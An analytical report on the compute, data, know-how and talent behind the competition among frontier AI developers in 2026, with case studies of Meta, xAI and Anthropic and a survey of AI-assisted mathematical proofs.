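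Forty local defeats of data centre projects do not amount to a national ban. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so a project that one town refuses may move elsewhere. Opposition matters more if it spreads to whole states or makes power more expensive everywhere. Some states already require data centres to provide their own power. A company like Google can afford to build power plants, but a small cloud company may not be able to, so these rules could hurt laboratories that rent from small cloud companies.

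### Training data

More compute is less useful without more data. A common rule in pretraining is to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text. Good text on the public internet is finite, and a model learns less from each repetition of the same text.

No 2026 figure measures the data shortage as directly as SK Hynix's margin measures the memory shortage. The best indirect evidence is that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had run out of useful data. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the result may not hold for other kinds of text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also concludes that data can keep growing to the end of the decade on existing trends.

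Developers have found substitutes for web text. They generate artificial text with existing models, and for reinforcement learning they use tasks whose answers can be marked reliably, which specialist suppliers sell to anyone who can pay. The supply of data therefore depends partly on money and compute. Data limits developers most in fields where answers are hard to mark, because a model can produce millions of legal strategies or research plans, but no program can identify the good ones.

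### Google's chips and data against Anthropic's

Google designs its own chips, owns them and decides who uses them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much as in the second quarter and two-fifths of all the computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these chips are for Anthropic, which pays for its share and has to negotiate for more.

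Google DeepMind also has room to expand that Anthropic lacks. It used less than half of Google's running compute at the end of 2025, so Google could have more than doubled DeepMind's compute without buying a chip. Google probably did not do this because it would have had to turn away cloud customers and take chips from profitable products. But it could still make that choice if the world's supply stopped growing, while Anthropic could only move chips from its own customers to its own researchers.

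Google designs its own chips but still faces the shortages. Its TPUs depend on TSMC's factories and use the same kind of memory as Nvidia's chips, and in 2026 Google was so short of compute that it rented some from SpaceX. Anthropic also has a contractual claim on Google's TPU output, for as long as Google honours the contracts.

The two companies are harder to compare on data, because neither discloses enough about how much it trains on. Google has a search engine that copies much of the web, and it owns YouTube, the largest collection of video. Anthropic has no comparable service, so it has to collect, license or buy most of its data, though Claude supplies some of its own. Google may not be free to train on everything it stores, since a business doesn't agree to have Gemini trained on its files just by keeping them in Google's cloud.

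Anthropic's smaller data holdings may matter little for its main business. Recordings of people using a coding assistant, where the customer permits training on them, show which attempts worked and where the model went wrong. YouTube contains little of that information, though it should help with models that understand video. The amount of data alone does not determine capability. In August 2026 Google was five months behind Anthropic despite having much more data, and Meta, with the posts of billions of people, was six months behind.

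### How an earlier forecast has fared

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips as possible limits on scaling. It concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips would be the tightest limits.

Its projections about supply have held up well. It projected that single sites could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and according to Epoch AI, a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had already reached about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026. Power and chips have also been tighter than data, as projected. Epoch AI reports that a follow-up study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that each bottleneck could probably be overcome.

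Developers have not used the supply in the way the 2024 study described. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, their average rate since 2020, they would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2029. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and final training runs use only a minority of a developer's compute. The largest possible training run is therefore now a poor measure of how the limits affect a developer.

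### Whether a slowdown would freeze the ranking

A shortage that cuts every developer's growth by the same proportion leaves their shares of compute unchanged. It can still make a lead last longer, because when the frontier rises half as fast, the same gap in index points equals twice as many months of progress. Shortages of wafers and memory mostly work this way, at least among the American developers. Limits on power, sites and contracts are more likely to change the developers' ranking, because one company may have a finished building while another waits for an electrical transformer.

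The argument that a slowdown would keep developers in their current order depends on those contracts. Companies have already booked much of the memory and the best sites for the next two years, so a developer that is behind could not move up by spending more, however much money it raised. This is a good argument that the ranking by compute would hold, but a weaker one that the ranking by capability would.

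The record so far gives this idea little support. New computing capacity grew fastest in 2023, yet GPT-4 stayed on top for the rest of that year. In 2026 capacity grew more slowly and customers ran short of it, yet Anthropic moved from just behind OpenAI to the front and Meta closed most of its gap. Neither case is a clean test, because the chips sold in 2023 took time to install and may have helped OpenAI's rivals in 2024, and supply in 2026 was still growing about 2.6-fold.

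Alternatively, a compute shortage could shift competition towards methods. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push companies to serve their models more efficiently, which would free chips for research.

Better methods would not cancel a large advantage in compute, because researchers need chips to find out which methods work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have enough compute that a good idea could put any of them ahead. A developer with a tenth as much would find it much harder to test its ideas at full scale, and it could not buy the chips to catch up in a slowdown.

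Even developers' shares of compute might change. SpaceX has already rented out chips that its own laboratory could have used. If supply stopped growing, other owners would be tempted to do the same, and compute would tend to move to whichever developer had the most paying customers.

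## Compute or know-how: what makes one developer's model better

Two developers with the same chips would not necessarily build equally good models. One might have cleaner data or a better training method, or its engineers might keep more of the chips busy. These advantages are hard to separate from the effect of compute, because the leading developers keep their methods secret and rarely disclose how much compute a model took.

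In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to separate the effects of compute and know-how, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, and inferred that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it.

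### How the MIT study separates the causes

The researchers needed a test score and a training compute figure for every model. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. For training compute, they multiplied six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4×10²³ FLOP. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

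ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

The left side is the log-odds of y, the model's score as a fraction. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 69% has 0.79 and 83% has 1.58. Using log-odds accounts for points getting harder to gain near 100%.

On the right, β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level, c is training compute, and β_c is the gain from ten times as much compute. The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute should raise a score from 50% to 69%, and another should raise it to 83%.

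The term δ_t depends only on when a model came out and captures shared progress, meaning better methods that spread through the whole field. The two and a half years are divided into three periods, and the later two are measured against the earliest.

The term ν_j depends only on which developer made the model. It captures developer-specific efficiency, the "secret sauce" of the title, which could come from private data, tuning methods, stronger models to learn from or better engineering. Ten large developers each have their own ν_j, measured against a group of small developers. The remaining term, ε, is how much better or worse a particular model does than its compute, date and developer would predict.

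Dividing an effect by β_c, which is 0.789, converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. For the last period, δ_t is 0.692, so the result is 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5. A model from late 2024 therefore scored as well as a model from early 2023 that had used 7.5 times as much compute.

### What the researchers found

Mertens and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They added the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit.

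| Source of the difference in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress | about 3% | about 5% |
| Developer | about 18% | 14% |
| Unexplained | 47% | 36% |

The study's best-known figure, that scale explains 80–90% of frontier performance, comes from a separate calculation for two models. Llama 2 70B was the best model of the earliest period, scoring 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best of the last period, scoring 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

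GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 log-odds higher than the other model. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The leftover term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored well below the score predicted from its estimated compute.

Know-how made much more difference among small models. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% took 10²³·¹ FLOP. A later Nvidia model reached that score with 10²¹·⁴, a fiftieth as much. If small developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. Microsoft and Nvidia each got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Efficiency also varied widely within a single developer. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

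### Whether compute therefore decides leadership

Compute may explain most of the improvement in frontier models over time but not which of today's models is best, much as age explains most of a child's growth between five and fifteen but not which of several fifteen-year-olds is tallest. By the MIT estimates, the best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, so little else could have explained much of the improvement. The gaps in compute between today's rivals are far smaller.

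Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their training runs differed by the same ratio, OpenAI would have an advantage of 0.13 in log-odds under the equation, enough to raise a score from 85% to 87%. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, the largest gap among the five American laboratories. The same gap in training runs would raise a score from 85% to 89%.

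Differences in efficiency could easily outweigh this. If efficiency within a developer follows a bell curve, the 41-fold spread means that a model one standard deviation above average does as well as an average model with 4.3 times the compute. But the true spread is probably narrower, because any error in a model's compute figure also gets counted as a difference in efficiency.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably such a mistake. The MIT researchers put it at 10²⁷·⁶ (about 4×10²⁷) FLOP. For large closed models they relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose figures they acknowledge are very uncertain. Epoch AI published an estimate about 60 times lower, 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. But it inferred that number from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it as evidence of how compute affects scores would be circular.

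The hardware is a better check on the MIT figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP. The total is about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of the MIT figure, if we take the middle of both ranges and a more realistic 30% of full speed. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

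With 2×10²⁶ in place of the MIT figure and the same β_c, compute contributes 1.9 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds, or about three-quarters. Compute therefore remains the main cause of progress over the period, but it no longer explains the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 looks less inefficient.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best late model, and compute contributed about twice as much as shared progress instead of four times as much. The table for this check contains an error, since its parts add up to 1.2, its printed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. The result supports the finding that compute mattered most, but not any precise share.

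The study also provides almost no evidence about which frontier developer is most efficient. Its estimates imply that OpenAI got about 10 times as much from its compute as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times. These estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI's 95% range runs from a fifth as much to more than 500 times as much. All three companies' models in the data are in the upper half by compute, so it is hard to separate the company's effect from that of using more compute. Most of the other models are open-weight, and many of these are variants of the same base models.

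### What changed after the data ended

The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which were then taking over the frontier. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because nobody had good figures for the compute these models use while answering. Including ten of them as a check made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, broke the pattern of ever-larger training runs: it was a better model from a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reinforcement learning techniques. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later stages, but the new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million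 of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary, because the later stages would soon need a lot of compute themselves. But it also noticed that the developers with the largest training runs had not been leading. The largest runs had grown fivefold a year, while most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

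OpenAI probably spent more developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The MIT equation includes only the compute used in the final run. If a developer spends a billion dollars on compute for experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of training, the equation counts the result as know-how rather than compute.

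The choice of test probably favours size too. MMLU-Pro tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and large models store more facts. Results were similar on a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute explained 73–75% of frontier performance and developer-specific efficiency mattered somewhat more than on MMLU-Pro. But both tests have short answers, and neither measures how well a model can work for hours on a large program, which is where developers now compete most fiercely for business customers.

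### What it costs to invent a better method

If developers can find good methods only through experiments that use a lot of compute, then know-how itself depends on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose makers described them in detail. For each method, he added up the compute used to train the models in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

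Most of the methods were cheap. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That much computation would cost about $90 on an H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at 25% of its peak. The most expensive method on the list, training a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, took 3.85×10²³ FLOP, or a little under $900,000 at the same rates.

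A quarter of the methods needed almost no training, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware briefly. One scheme for splitting a training run among many chips required hardware as fast as almost 500 H100s.

Barnett calculated that about half of the methods could have been developed under either a limit of eight H100s or a limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019). The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continues, developing a typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Any frontier developer has several hundred times that many chips.

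These figures leave out failed ideas, as Barnett acknowledges. If only one idea in 50 works, and testing each costs $900,000, finding the good one costs $45 million. Developers also have to check whether a method still works in a much larger model, often in later experiments that his count misses. He could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or any reinforcement learning.

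A small laboratory can have an excellent idea, but a large one can test many more ideas. Once an idea is published, any developer can use it. DeepSeek had invented only five of the 17 methods that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. Published methods that need little compute are part of shared progress, and they help a developer that is short of chips keep up more than they help any developer take the lead.

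### Meta before and after its rebuild

Meta had slightly more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2024, but by August 2025 its best model was three times as far behind the frontier as Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Meta had also been training Llama 4 Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times GPT-4's. Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from other laboratories.

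Meta then spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the network's design, the method of adjusting parameters and the choice of data. To measure the improvement, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to the results and calculated how much compute the new recipe would need to reach a given level of capability. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute used by Llama 4 Maverick, the company's previous model, to reach the same level. Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Life After Llama*.

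Some of that tenfold saving was available to everyone. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and Muse Spark came out a year after Llama 4. That leaves at least another threefold saving, which Meta must have gained by finding new methods or by learning what its rivals already knew. The tenfold figure is Meta's own and compares the new recipe with a weak predecessor, so it does not show that Meta had overtaken anyone.

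Meta's compute also quadrupled during 2025, and it hired many researchers, so know-how does not explain all of the improvement. But the tenfold figure measures capability per unit of compute, which more chips would not raise directly. Llama 4 shows most clearly that know-how matters. Meta had plenty of chips and money but fell more than a year behind because its methods were poor, and it then fixed much of the problem in less than a year.

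Muse Spark was still six points behind the frontier, so a good pretraining recipe and a million H100 equivalents were evidently not enough for Meta to lead. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in tasks that take many steps, both of which depend heavily on training after pretraining.

### xAI's large clusters

xAI has twice had the largest known training run, and neither run put it in front. Grok-3, from February 2025, took about 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶. That was about 22 times as much as GPT-4 and perhaps 13 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month. Grok 4 used slightly more. Yet no xAI model topped Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026.

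Part of the explanation is that xAI got less work out of each chip. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported data from an internal xAI memo on "Model Flops Utilization", the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful computation for the model. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia chips and a rate of around 11%. A researcher at a rival company said most developers found it hard to get above 40%. At that rate, about 137,500 chips would do as much useful work as xAI's 500,000.

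The 11% covers only a few weeks, and utilisation drops whenever researchers stop to study their results, so the comparison with 40% may exaggerate the difference. But xAI also had problems with its data centres. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, xAI wanted to train Grok on three sites at once, and slow network links between them caused delays. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chip, and because the chips in a training run have to stay synchronised, the newer ones had to wait for the older ones.

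SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental. Anthropic could use it to serve customers, which requires much less coordination than training a model because a small group of chips can handle a request without waiting for the others.

xAI is a weaker counterexample if one looks at all of its compute. At the end of 2025 it had the least of the five American laboratories. It seems to have put an unusually large share into single runs, which would have left fewer chips for experiments. Its record is therefore good evidence against the idea that the biggest final run wins, but it fits the idea that total R&D compute matters.

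xAI's lag is not permanent either. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, which tests tool use and multi-step work, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Three months later, Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 could pass Opus within months.

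### Anthropic with fewer chips than OpenAI

Anthropic had about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about two-thirds as much a year later, but by summer 2026 it had the best released model. Its models were better at coding well before that, even when compared with much larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP, with a wide margin of error, based on Anthropic's remark that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If GPT-4.5 took 2×10²⁶ FLOP, that is about six times as much compute.

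Anthropic's leaders presented the smaller fleet as a choice. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in early 2026 that the scaling law still held but that scale was not the only route to success (Chang and Hsiao, *Anthropic champions efficiency over scale in AI infrastructure race*). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, gave a financial reason. He said a company that bought enough compute for tenfold revenue growth in a year would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

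Anthropic had fewer chips than its main rival, so it had an interest in saying that chips are not everything, just as OpenAI had an interest in telling its investors the opposite. Anthropic's spending is better evidence. Within months it was renting Colossus 1 and paying extra for short-term capacity, which it would probably not have done if its methods had made more chips unnecessary.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in R&D compute was also smaller than their total compute suggests, probably only about 22% at the end of 2025. Good methods could easily make up for a gap that size, though nobody has yet shown that they could make up for a tenfold one.

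The case also shows why a simple comparison of compute and capability can mislead, since a developer with successful models can afford more compute. The three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also had the best models the following August. But a year earlier Anthropic had no more compute than Meta or xAI. It could afford to grow faster partly because its models sold well.

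### A forecast from early 2026

At the start of 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to predict which developer would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies from 1 (best) to 5 on each of five factors.

| Developer | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
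| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average across the factors, but the author picked Anthropic because he thought talent and R&D automation mattered most. He didn't expect Anthropic's shortage of data and compute to slow it down much. He took its good models as strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

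He did not say how much more weight he gave those two factors, but the ranks show how much his pick required. Suppose talent and R&D automation each count w times as much as each of the other three. The totals, where lower is better, are:

Anthropic: 1 + 5 + 5 + w(1 + 1) = 11 + 2w

Google: 2 + 1 + 1 + w(3 + 3) = 4 + 6w

OpenAI: 3 + 3 + 4 + w(2 + 2) = 10 + 4w

If talent and R&D automation each count w times as much as model quality, data or compute, Google's total is 11 + 2w and Anthropic's is 4 + 6w. They tie at w = 1.75, and Anthropic leads at any higher weight. The author gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place", and their totals are equal when w = 3. The two factors he favoured then make up two-thirds of the total weight.

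The overall ranking depends as much on the order in the compute column as on the weight given to each column. FutureSearch ranked xAI second on compute, OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last, partly because it considered planned data centres and favoured companies that owned their chips. Epoch AI's later estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI first, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If Epoch's order replaces FutureSearch's, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie with an average of 2.2, and any extra weight on talent and R&D automation puts Anthropic first.

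Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so first and second place are one rank apart whether the leader has 10% more compute or ten times as much. One person assigned the talent and automation ranks using his own judgement, and he may have rated Anthropic's staff more highly because its models were doing well.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the pick looks good. Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index, where Google, which had the best average, is third. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic is roughly level with OpenAI. Suppose someone had thought talent and automation were as likely to decide the race as compute and data, and had given Anthropic a 50% chance of winning in the first case and 25% in the second. An Anthropic win should raise their confidence in talent and automation from 50% to 67%.

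Even that may be too generous, because the simpler rule that the best developer stays the best gives the same prediction without considering talent. FutureSearch had already ranked Anthropic first for model quality in January. On Epoch AI's index, the same rule would have picked OpenAI, which was slightly ahead then and is now about level. Any w above 3 gives the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, which matches the current Artificial Analysis ranking, but it is easy to find a weight that fits once the result is known. The forecast would have been a sharper test if it had stated its weights in advance.

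## Researchers and research output

FutureSearch picked Anthropic partly because one forecaster thought highly of its staff. A less subjective comparison would use each company's research output: the papers its researchers publish and how often others cite them, the models they build, the methods rivals adopt, or the open problems their AI systems solve. The ranking depends on which measure is chosen, and company secrecy distorts all of them.

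### Papers, models and methods

Citations show whose ideas other people used, but they don't measure who gained from them. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 in a heavily cited paper, and OpenAI later used the design to build ChatGPT. Google DeepMind also has the best-known scientific result of any AI laboratory, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but OpenAI had the best language model for nearly all of the following year.

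A method that a company keeps secret earns no citations but may help it more than a famous paper. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. If DeepMind then published less, outsiders could not tell whether it was doing less research or keeping more of it private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. In November 2026 Anthropic redacted evidence from an outside evaluation by METR because the evidence might help other developers.

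Counting papers became even less useful once AI could write them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counted 372 results in the same release. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day over a sign error, as Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reported, and 38 of 290 computer-checked files did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. Google posted a batch of six papers in November. The difference in volume may reflect how much each company chose to publish as much as what its AI could do.

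Most of the leading companies' models were close together in early 2026. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 in March, followed by xAI's at 1,495, Google's at 1,494 and OpenAI's at 1,481. By the formula used for chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only 53% of the time. Meta's model was rated 1,335, so they would prefer Anthropic's answer to Meta's 72% of the time. Arena measures people's preferences, which are not quite the same as capability. xAI came second there but was fourth on Epoch AI's index a few weeks earlier.

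Measuring research output by how many other developers adopt a method favours developers that publish their methods. DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a separate model to judge each answer, and many other developers now use it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so they would rank low on this measure even if their methods were the best.

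### Staff numbers, retention and moves

Total headcount is a poor guide to research strength. In August 2025 OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff, according to The Verge. Google and Meta don't report their AI laboratories' headcounts separately to investors. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day, which show the roles the companies want to fill but not whom they hire.

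The evidence on employee retention is better. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), from the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

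Company size could explain part of those ratios. If a company with 3,000 employees and one with 1,000 each lose 1% of their staff to the other, 30 people go one way and 10 the other, a ratio of three to one, even though neither company is more attractive. That size difference would not explain a ratio of eight to one, so Anthropic probably was the more attractive employer in early 2025. Its stock-market listing could change that, because employees who can sell their shares have less reason to stay.

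Meta made the most expensive attempt to buy talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new laboratory. It also hired many researchers from rivals, including Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI, who became the laboratory's chief scientist. Wired reported that two of the recruits went back to OpenAI within a month.

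The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, closed most of Meta's gap to the frontier in April 2026. Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and it scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65. The recruits and Meta's extra compute seem to have helped make the company competitive again, though not the leader.

### Proofs by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI systems solved so many open problems in the second half of 2026 that listing them has become a popular way to compare developers. The amount of human help varied widely.

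OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, the task of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method can always get at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

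Another paper in the release gave a method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in fewer steps. Since the 1960s the best method had needed about n log n steps for n data points. OpenAI's needed about n(log n)^0.9999999999999, which for a million points saves roughly one step in three trillion. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the minimum, in the standard model of such calculations, is about n√(log n) steps. For a million points that is less than a quarter of the steps the 1960s method needs. These formulas ignore constant factors, which could still make the new method slower in practice.

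People did little to produce the October results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It is unclear whether the Unique Games and Fourier papers were typical, or how much people helped with the November result.

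An internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. One was that checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. The exponent is now 1.9992 instead of 2, which reduces the time for a million numbers by about 1%. The other was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP) takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. That exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, then published it as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

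Anthropic's invariant-subspace result, from 2 December, needed less help. Bounded linear operators are rules for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator maps some smaller subspace into itself. An internal Claude model built one that does not. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

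Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture the same day. In some extensions of the ordinary whole numbers, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups. One prediction is that, across a family called the imaginary quadratic fields, a part of the group called the ℓ-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 for every odd prime ℓ. Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971 but had not proved it for any larger prime. DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved it for ℓ = 5. They had one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, a visiting researcher at DeepMind (新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026)).

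A week earlier the same agent system, Cogentic, had produced six papers without any mathematician's involvement. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that the system worked from the problem statements alone. Two of the papers give faster proven methods for factoring large numbers. One method has a constant of 105 in its running-time formula, compared with about 1.92 for the method used in practice, so it would not make factoring faster on real computers.

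### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

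Alpöge and Claude produced the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to settle the hypothesis. The model failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined, according to Anthropic. In the later attempt, Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to adapt a method that had worked for a related problem about curves (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this long exchange between an expert and a model with OpenAI's use of single prompts.

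Two other claims can cause confusion. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros within a strip instead of on a line. It was still a major result because most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it, as the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The other claim comes from a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement, and readers using AI models reported problems in it the same day, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

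### Whether such results show who leads

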